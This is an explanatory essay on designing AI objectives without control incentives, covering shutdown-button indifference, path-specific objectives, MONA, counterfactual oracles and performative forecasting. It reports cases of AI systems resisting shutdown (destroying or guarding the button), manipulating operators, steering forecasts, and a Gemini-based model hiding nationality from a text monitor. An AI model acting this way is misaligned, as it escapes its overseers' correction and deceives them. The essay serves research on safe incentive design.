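Carey's thesis adds the concept of an impact incentive, which includes side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X when X and a utility are both downstream of the decision, even if X isn't on a path from the decision to the utility.

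The redesigned recommender passes the earlier test for users' later opinions but fails this one. If a first panda post has a 0.6 chance of a click, its only optimal choice is to show pandas, which changes the opinions of 60 percent of users. Under a baseline policy of showing cats, nobody's opinion of pandas would change.

A designer can discourage this with an impact measure, which subtracts a penalty for moving X away from its baseline. In this example, the redesigned system scores pandas about 0.41 predicted clicks higher than cats. A penalty of 0.7 clicks for each user whose opinion changes reduces that advantage by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is just enough to make the system choose cats.

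However, the penalty puts the user's later opinions back on a path from the decision to the utility. As Carey points out, this again gives the system an instrumental control incentive on them, now to keep them near the baseline. He thinks this could be useful if political content creators were pushing users towards extremism and the designers wanted the recommender to resist. But if the baseline is the user's present opinions, the system would also gain by discouraging her from developing new interests on her own. A designer who only wants the system not to manipulate her should therefore avoid such a penalty.

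### More than one decision

The theorems above cover an agent that makes only one decision. When an agent makes several, its incentive at one decision can depend on what it does at another. Carey gives the example of a lock whose combination is 9, 9. An agent that has entered 9 first has an incentive to control the second digit, but an agent that has entered 8 does not, because no second digit will open the lock.

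The test for a single decision can still rule out incentives. Carey proves that if we treat every other decision as a chance event and find no path from the remaining decision through X to a utility, that decision has no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the agent does elsewhere. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older graphical test for strategic reliance to find which decisions depend on each other. One decision relies on another if changing the policy at the second can change which policy is best at the first, as with the digits of the lock.

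In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the path test to design a training method for language models and other agents that act in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total reward from that point on, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The overseer may not base this judgment on what the action led to. The agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

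In one of their experiments, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reviews simulated loan applications in which nationality, the restricted variable, affects how well the loan performs. The model first rewrites the application, while a monitor checks the text for references to nationality, and then accepts or rejects the applicant. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor missed, and used it for the decision. The model had an incentive in the first step to control what it would read in the second, and this defeated the attempt to exclude nationality. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this.

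Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgment, for example by making an action look more promising than it is. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating could return when the approval depended on outcomes. The agent also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

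A recommender that chose each post only for its own immediate click would also pick cats in Holtman's example, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, and it wouldn't need a model of the user's original opinions. But this removes the incentive to change the user's opinions only if the change would lead to more clicks at a later step. If a provocative headline changes the user's mood and so gets a click on the same post, the recommender still has an incentive to influence that mood.

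### Limits of the diagrams

Like the test for response incentives, the path test requires knowing the causal structure and doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Carey thinks it works best when experts know the structure but not the exact size of the effects. Experts often know the structure because much of it follows from how they designed the agent and its objective. Researchers continue to use the diagrams for new problems. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

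The recommender's diagram is the same whether the incentive is strong or negligible. Suppose the user clicks a first panda post with probability 0.6, and reading it raises her chance of clicking the next from 0.60 to only 0.61. Her change of opinion is then worth about 0.03 clicks, compared with 1.62 if she goes on to click every panda post. A designer with enough data could calculate the strength of the incentive directly, but would then have little need for the diagram.

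Finally, whether the diagram shows an incentive depends on what the designer treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If we treat only the part that picks actions as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which already exists when it chooses. Its effect on the future then counts as a side effect, and the diagram no longer shows the incentive.

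The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another learns to score them. The first part behaves as if trying to control the environment, although it has no incentive to by the single-agent definition. A designer who wants to rule out manipulation should therefore treat the whole system as the agent, and use the actual reward on which the scores are based as its utility.

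## Objectives that leave out effects through one channel

The redesigned recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, so it gains nothing by changing them. A designer can try the same approach with another restricted variable, X, by scoring a decision on all its effects except those it has through X. To calculate this score, she has to give X some value that doesn't depend on the decision. If she chooses that value poorly, the agent can lose its forecast of X as well as its incentive to influence X.

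### Two copies of the action

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) develops an idea of Chris Olah's into a general formula for such objectives. One of her examples is an AI that maximizes a reward signal, where the channel to ignore, X, is the source code of the program that produces the signal. The AI should earn as much reward as it can without counting anything it would gain by rewriting the code.

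Let d be the agent's plan, which gives a probability for each action, and let U(C) be the utility of the outcome C. The formula scores an alternative plan, d′, against d:

score of d′ against d = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, X ~ P(X | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(X))

Here E means an average, ~ means "drawn from", and do() marks an intervention, like setting off the burglar alarm by hand. The action appears twice. A comes from the agent's actual plan and affects only X, while A′ comes from the alternative plan and affects everything else. A plan is optimal if no alternative scores higher against it than the plan itself does.

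Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the number and copies it, and the agent earns 1 only if the two numbers differ. X is the opponent's number. Under the formula, "always pick 1" is not optimal, because picking 0 would earn 1 if the opponent's number stayed at 1. "Always pick 0" is not optimal for the same reason. The only optimal plan is to pick either number with equal probability. A and A′ then differ half the time, so the formula gives this plan a value of 0.5, although the agent actually earns 0 whatever it picks.

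Taylor also applies the formula to a shutdown button. The agent can take four actions, and the operators press the button if the agent makes ten paperclips.

| Action | Button | Utility if the button is up | Utility if the button is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Down | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Up | 9 | 0 |

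An ordinary maximizer destroys the button, because 9 is the most it can actually get. Under Taylor's formula, destroying the button never scores higher than making ten paperclips, since the button's position is the same either way. For a similar reason, pressing the button never scores higher than shutting down at once. The optimal plan is to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips half the time, which scores 5.

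The agent therefore leaves the button alone, but it actually earns 0 whichever action it takes, because somebody presses the button when it makes paperclips and nobody does when it shuts down. The formula removes the incentive to tamper by making the agent plan as if its choice and the button were unrelated, but in this game they are closely related.

### Utility indifference

Taylor notes that her rule resembles an older proposal, utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A very capable AI could avoid being destroyed by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's utility function so that the AI values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. The designer can do this without understanding the original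 utility function, by subtracting the average utility of the worlds with an explosion and adding the average utility of the worlds that have the same history but no explosion.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. They start with a utility function for normal operation, N, and another that rewards shutting down, S. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If somebody does, it gets S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action, a:

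correction(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a]

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from normal operation and 0 from a shutdown, and the operators press the shutdown button half the time. The agent could deceive them into never pressing it, but this would lower its utility by 1. Without the correction, its expected utility is 5 if it is honest and 9 if it deceives them. With the correction, a shutdown is also worth 10, so honesty gives 10 and deception still gives 9. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down when it sees the button pressed, because its later actions can't change the correction.

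Until then, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, even though it knows someone might. This causes two problems. Suppose the agent writes the software for some heavy machinery, and can save 0.1 by leaving out the code that stops the machines in a shutdown. A shutdown with the machines still running is worth −100. The correction grows to compensate for this loss, so both outcomes are worth 10.1 to the agent, and it leaves the code out.

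The other problem involves a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays up only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility of normal operation, given no press, is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so it expects 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could change how the coin landed.

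Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about interventions might solve this. A comment on *A shutdown problem proposal* gives a version where the agent, after a press, receives S plus what normal operation would have been worth if someone had forced the button to stay up. Forcing the button doesn't affect the coin, so this is worth 5. With the arm, the agent then gets 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, which is still more than 5. Taylor's formula does better here because it takes the probability of a press from the other copy of the action. Building the arm therefore can't raise the score, and if building it lowers the score even slightly, the agent won't build it.

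Interventions also create problems, which Taylor describes in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She considers an agent that cares only about rare occasions when a hidden random mechanism jams the button or sets it off. On those occasions, pressing the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to influence the operators' decision to press it. But the agent also treats the button's position as unrelated to what the operators intend, so it will accept bad bets. Worse, if the operators press a jammed button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent with bombs, which gives it an incentive to prevent that, perhaps by manipulating them.

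### When the agent can see what will decide X

In the discussion of Taylor's post, one reader gave an example in which the agent can't influence X. The agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterward, someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if the button isn't pressed, and anything else is worth 0.

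Under Taylor's formula, the button's position comes from a separate copy of the situation, so the button is down half the time whatever the coin in front of the agent shows. A paperclip therefore always scores 1.5 and a staple 1.0.

| Plan | Score under Taylor's formula | What the agent really earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |

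The agent always makes paperclips and loses 1.0 compared with following the coin. There was no influence on X to leave out, and the rule discarded the evidence about X.

One reply was that the rule should do this, since the coin matters only through the button. The objector answered that designers also want an agent to start shutting down safely when it sees people reaching for the shutdown button, without trying to affect whether they press it. Taylor's rule gives the agent no reason to start shutting down at that point.

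The objection also applies to other indifference methods. In a comment on *Stop button: towards a causal solution*, a hypothetical AI locks the doors to its shutdown button while people are trying to reach it. The AI cares only about people who want a shutdown because of a random intervention. These people want one for ordinary reasons, so the AI does not treat their wishes as evidence.

Armstrong, in *The best value indifference method so far*, agrees that his earlier methods failed to distinguish learning what people intend from influencing it, and proposes to correct only for the influence. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operators wanting it to shut down. If it asks them a leading question, its estimate will become either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. The average is 0.6, so the leading wording raises the expected estimate by 0.1. Armstrong's method subtracts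 0.1 from both results, leaving 0.8 or 0.2. The agent still learns from the answer but gains nothing from the leading wording. After many such corrections, however, the agent may be following goals that differ from the ones the operators want.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar and colleagues) offers a more general way to separate the two. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political opinions are an example, because it may be unethical to rank them. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a designer from rewarding a trading system for moving it. The program that calculates the reward can be delicate too, because an agent that alters it may no longer receive the penalty for doing so.

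The delicate state is X here. To score an action, a, the designer chooses a default action, ā, and calculates:

score of a = the utility if the agent takes a, but X follows the course it would have taken under ā

The name comes from causal graphs: the objective counts only effects that travel along paths avoiding X. Because no such path leads from the action to X, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for X:

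- **Policy baseline:** predict how X would develop from the present situation under a trusted default policy.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how X normally develops from the present situation.
- **Fixed state:** keep X at its present value.

The recommender that maximized the clicks predicted from users' original opinions was using a fixed state. Farquhar and colleagues describe Taylor's rule as another special case that applies mostly to agents that make only one decision.

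In the coin example, how much the agent earns depends on the baseline. The coin has landed before the agent acts, so a policy baseline can take the result into account as part of the present situation. After heads, the button would go down under any default policy, so a paperclip scores 3 and a staple 0. After tails, a paperclip scores 0 and a staple 2. The agent therefore follows the coin and earns the full 2.5. A state baseline gives the same result if its rule includes the coin. If the rule says only that the button goes down half the time, the agent goes back to making paperclips and earns 1.5. If the baseline is a fixed state, the agent always makes staples, because the button is up when it chooses, and earns 1.0.

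Suppose the agent could also press the button itself. An ordinary maximizer would press it after tails and make a paperclip, earning 3 every time. Under the policy baseline, the agent calculates its score after tails as if the button were still up, even if it presses the button, so a paperclip scores 0 and the agent makes a staple. It gives up 0.5 on average by not controlling the button but keeps the 1.0 that the coin's information is worth. This agent forecasts X and responds to it without trying to change it, as the recommender's designers wanted.

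A baseline that changes with the evidence can give an agent a reason to modify itself before the evidence arrives. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes a rule by Armstrong that gives X a probability based on evidence but not on the agent's action. According to a comment on the note, an agent following such a rule might modify itself to stop updating that probability. In the coin example, before the coin lands, a baseline that treats the button as independent of everything else gives a score of 1.25 for following the coin and 1.5 for always making paperclips. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.25 of its score to become an agent that ignores the coin.

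The exact path-specific formula avoids this because it uses the same background circumstances for X as for the rest of the world. If the coin lands heads, the button goes down in the calculation too, and following the coin scores 2.5 even in advance. Designers lose this protection if they approximate the formula by drawing X separately from a probability distribution.

### The person on the path

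Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The table gives the reward for each action.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the game ends | 1, and the game ends |
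| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the game ends |
| Push | 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, earning 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so in its calculation the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Because the short way scores nothing in that calculation, the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If pushing also carried a penalty of 11 that neither agent knew about, the ordinary agent's total would be −1 and the path-specific agent's would still be 1.

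The researchers then made the path-specific agent act at random 10 percent of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty. The agent doesn't push anyone in order to reach the ice cream, but it adapts once the person is in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want. A drawback is that the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out.

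### Drift in a simulated recommender

Their other experiment used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built to study hidden incentives in recommenders. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Clicking makes users more loyal and so more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. This selection favors recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

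Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair for a service to win loyalty by being good. To select among recommenders, they scored each one with preferences held at a baseline. The fixed-state version used the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline used a prediction of how preferences would change if the system recommended articles at random. Under the state baseline, each user came to like her favorite type of article slightly more at every step.

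Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

But the drift continued. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' method, which moves recommenders between groups of users, at first slowed learning and so reduced drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further. The simulation assumes that exposure increases interest, so it is weak evidence of how fast real preferences drift.

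### Why removing the incentive may not be enough

To conclude that an agent is safe, a designer also needs X to be stable, meaning that side effects on X are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they describe a case in which the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalize her. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone would still radicalize this user, much like the mobile game in Armstrong and Gorman's objection. Proving that a system is stable seems hard because the designer would have to consider every way the agent might normally behave, whereas a single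 bad outcome can prove that it is unstable.

Estimating the score is difficult too. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user visit the site more often. The objective should count the extra clicks that come directly from those visits, but not the clicks that come from her opinions changing as she sees more posts. To measure only the permitted effect, an experimenter would need to observe her visiting more often while holding the opinions she would have formed at her usual rate of visits. No experiment can do this, because the same person can't visit at both rates.

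This is why path-specific effects generally can't be identified from experiments, apart from effects over a single time step. In a simulation, the designer can calculate both conditions with the same random events and combine them. Outside a simulation, she needs extra assumptions about how the two conditions are related. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the baseline for X doesn't depend on the agent's action. But a poor estimate may still produce poor recommendations.

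### Choosing the baseline

A default policy can be a good baseline even if it would be a bad policy to follow. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if an occasional human check finds a mistake. The robot learns to give everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

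The solution is to reward each drink according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. Following that policy would lose an average of 1 per guest, but it would show the designer which guests are adults, because only adults would get wristbands. Under the new reward, giving a teenager a wristband no longer makes serving him profitable, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

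This approach doesn't suit an off switch, because the operators need to control the agent through the actual button. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* points out that if the baseline is a policy of acting at random, under which nobody would press the button, the agent would be confident that the button is up and wouldn't use any resources to check it. The baselines proposed by Farquhar and colleagues start again from the present situation at each decision, so an agent that can see a pressed button will take it into account. The same feature led the agent in the ice cream game to take advantage of its own accident.

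MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the AI's incentive to control any later state, so the designer doesn't have to decide which of those states are delicate or predict how they would have developed.

### Whether an off switch should leave the agent indifferent

Some recent proposals give the agent a positive reason to preserve its off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks utilities strictly instead of balancing them, and puts keeping the switch available and communicating truthfully ahead of the task. This agent accepts any loss on its task to keep the switch working, whereas an indifferent agent accepts none. The designer gives up non-control, since the agent now has an incentive to influence access to the switch, but she wants it to have that incentive. The paper also proves that neither being corrigible nor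 being beneficial overall guarantees the other.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) stays closer to the original aim. It gives a way to modify any goal so that the agent obeys the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, and otherwise pursues the goal. An extension addresses the problem that led to the unstoppable machinery, which is that the agent can create new agents.

Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown and requires only that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. This requirement is weaker than indifference. An indifferent agent meets it, but has no reason to warn its operators when its work is about to cause a catastrophe.

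## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The agents in the last two sections choose posts, opponents and paperclips, and their designers try to stop them benefiting from their influence on X. A system that only forecasts X can influence it too, because releasing a forecast is an action that can change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, forecasting a bank run can cause one, and a collision warning can prevent the collision it predicts.

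The forecaster that tells operators whether they will need to switch off an agent is performative too, if a reassuring forecast makes them relax.

### When the honest forecast scores worst

Developers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports what it believes. Under squared error, for example, if the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, announcing 0.3 gives an expected error of 0.21, and any other announcement gives more. This guarantee assumes that the announcement doesn't change the chance of a shutdown.

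Suppose instead that a high forecast makes the operators watchful, so that announcing a probability p leads them to switch the agent off with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast is a fixed point if announcing it makes it true. Here that requires p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only solution is 0.5. The expected squared error of announcing p is:

(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Announced probability | Real probability of a shutdown | Expected squared error |
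|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The only self-consistent forecast has the largest error. A forecaster selected for accuracy on realized outcomes will announce 0 or 1, because either one pushes the operators towards behavior that is easier to predict. The two extremes have equal error in this example, but a slight change breaks the tie. If the real probability is 0.09 + 0.8p, announcing 0 gives an error of 0.09 and announcing 1 gives 0.11. The forecaster then predicts no shutdown, and 91 percent of the time there isn't one. Although nobody gave it a goal about shutdowns, it has an instrumental control incentive on X because a path leads from its announcement through the operators to its score.

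### How general the problem is

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally help. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, they construct a case with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if the relation between forecasts and outcomes comes from a broad family of smooth random functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

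At a fixed point, the forecaster reports its true belief, which is where the expected score under a proper scoring rule peaks if the outcome's probability is held fixed. A tiny misreport therefore barely lowers the score directly. But it also shifts the outcome's probability slightly, which has a larger effect on the expected score unless both outcomes would score equally well. So the forecaster can usually gain by shading its report in one direction.

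The more a forecast influences the outcome, the further the best-scoring forecast can be from the real probability. For squared error with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that this error is at most half the strength of the influence. If raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the real probability by 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 points, and some cases reach that limit. In simulations with randomly generated influence, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

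With only two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired. But such a rule rewards accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it may forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general.

A forecaster can also steer events while forecasting honestly. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a bank run, and readers react to the announcement. Three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are fixed points, meaning that announcing one makes it the true probability, so any of them would be honest. The expected squared error at a fixed point p is p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that minimizes error has a reason to avoid 0.6. Whether it announces 0.1 or 0.9 largely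 decides what happens to the bank, and its record will look excellent either way. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A released forecast's accuracy therefore can't establish that the forecaster didn't steer.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between several forecasters as a remedy. If one forecaster's gain is another's loss, none gains by making the world easier for all of them to predict.

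### Fitting the outcomes without choosing them

Squared error leads to extreme forecasts when the forecaster chooses a forecast and its consequences together, but not by itself. Perdomo and colleagues study an alternative, performative stability, which holds when a forecast is the best response to the outcomes it produced. In Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

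Repeated retraining can reach such a point. Suppose the developers release a forecast of 0.9, observe shutdowns 82 percent of the time, and refit the forecaster to those outcomes. The new forecast is 0.82, which leads to shutdowns 75.6 percent of the time. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. The scoring rule is the same one that favored 0 and 1, but each round treats the previous round's outcomes as fixed data, so a forecast can't improve its score by changing them.

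The forecasts still influence the world. In the bank example, retraining that starts slightly below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, while retraining that starts slightly above it drifts up to 0.9. The starting point determines the bank's prospects, although nothing selected for either result. In the earlier terms, this is a side effect without an incentive, though that distinction may not matter to the depositors.

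### When selection between learners restores the incentive

Developers who fit their models to fixed data can still select for steering if they choose between the models based on accuracy in use. Suppose a company tries two shutdown forecasters on real operators. One announces a shutdown probability of 0.5 and has an error of 0.25. The other always announces 0 and has an error of 0.10, so the company keeps it.

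Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with very small learners. In their terms, an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed if the training process would lead a capable enough learner to act on it, and pursued if the learner does act on it. An incentive can therefore be present for years and have no effect until someone changes the training method.

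In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. Its best forecast at any one step is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this effect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made less accurate predictions at one step to make later predictions easier.

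In the second test, cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its reward at the next step by 1. The agent was trained only on immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. With population-based training it often did, even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it is receiving the reward for that when selection takes place. Q-learning failed in a similar way without any selection between learners, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

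The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited the next learner in that copy. This mostly worked in the two small tests, though with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20 percent. It didn't work in the simulated recommender. Population-based training increased the drift in users only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so tests on less accurate ones could have missed the problem.

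These are toy experiments from 2020 with a built-in opportunity to shift the data. But they show that the stated objective alone doesn't determine whether a system will steer, because the objective was the same with and without the extra selection.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to score forecasts only when they can't have had any effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely capable, that it maximizes reward, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it.

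Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. It gives an answer, and a random mechanism then occasionally hides that answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the event, compares it with the answer and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is therefore:

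reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is its prediction of what will happen in that case, and a manipulative answer earns no extra reward.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, with the reward attached to the copy where nobody reads the answer, so no path leads from the answer through the real world to the reward. In effect, this is a path-specific objective that excludes any influence the answer has by being read.

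Suppose the operators would switch the agent off with probability 0.3 if they saw no forecast. The oracle forecasts 0.3, they read it, and the probability rises to 0.34. The forecast is slightly wrong because it gives the probability for the case where nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this effect in an experiment with 26 imaginary companies, where investors and consumers reacted to a forecast of each company's profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero only on the answers nobody read.

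This kind of error is welcome in a warning. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody listened.

The other drawbacks are harder to accept. The automated system must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment after an erasure. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it gets feedback about once every hundred questions. After an erasure, users can't ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence it was supposed to ignore.

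Holtman's version lets people read every answer, because answers are erased only in the planning world, the deliberately altered model in which his agents calculate their choices. But the forecast then depends on a model of what happens when nobody reads it, and there are no longer real erasures to test that model against.

### Predicting agents without being one

A counterfactual oracle may still have goals, and its design only ensures that manipulating its readers doesn't help it achieve them. LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a more ambitious proposal called Scientist AI, which aims to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

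They distinguish predicting what agents do from being an agent that chooses predictions to influence events. A system can forecast that a salesman will lie without lying itself. They think current language models blur this distinction for two reasons. First, training on human text teaches a model to continue it, and people write to achieve goals, so the model may pick up their drives. Second, further training rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Later evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does make models follow their graders.

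The first remedy is a process called contextualization, which sorts every record in the dataset into one of two forms before training. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, the dataset would contain the fact that the Flat Earth Society's website made a claim in 2025, but the truth of the claim would be a separate, unobserved variable. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that this is meant to keep the predictor from having to agree with its sources. If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people who say so without having to believe them.

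The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating initial beliefs on all the data. The initial beliefs and the data fully determine this target, so a preference about what an answer will cause cannot affect it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could explain a record. When the record is a claim, these proposals must include the possibility that the claim is true. The predictor therefore has to estimate what is true as well as what people say, and users ask it about what is true.

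The second remedy, consequence invariance, would rule out the company's trial of two shutdown forecasters, because the company chose between them by how well they performed in use.

### Asking "if you were to output q"

A predictor has to account for how its forecasts affect the outcome to get the numbers right, but it might then exploit that influence. The proposal therefore splits the problem into two parts.

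During training, the predictor answers only conditional questions. Fornasiere and colleagues ask it how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. In the shutdown example, the correct answers are 0.1 when q is 0, 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.9 when q is 1. Each question fixes the announced forecast q in advance, so the predictor gains nothing by preferring one announcement to another.

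A separate program, the scaffold, selects the forecast to release. It searches for a value of q that the predictor would still give after that value was released, which in this case is 0.5. If there are several such values, as in the bank example, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. It could release 0.1 in that example because a bank run does harm. If no value qualifies, the scaffold picks the one that comes closest. No value would qualify if, for example, the operators always switched the agent off after a forecast below 0.5 and never did otherwise.

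The proposal moves the choice of forecast from the learned network to a program that people can read, which is an improvement on a forecaster that chooses silently. But someone still has to choose between a calm forecast and an alarming one, and in the bank example that choice affects the outcome whoever makes it.

It also depends on the predictor answering the conditional questions correctly, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this "remains an open problem". Most values of q are never released, so there is no record of what they would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding the results of small, staged performative situations to the training data. Those results would have to generalize to high-stakes forecasts that nobody could safely stage.

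### What consequence invariance excludes

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which accuracy doesn't prevent a predictor from steering the outcome. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and any probability of an upward move between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability once it is announced. A predictor whose goal is to bring the number to 10 can announce 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Each forecast is correct, and together they move the number to 10.

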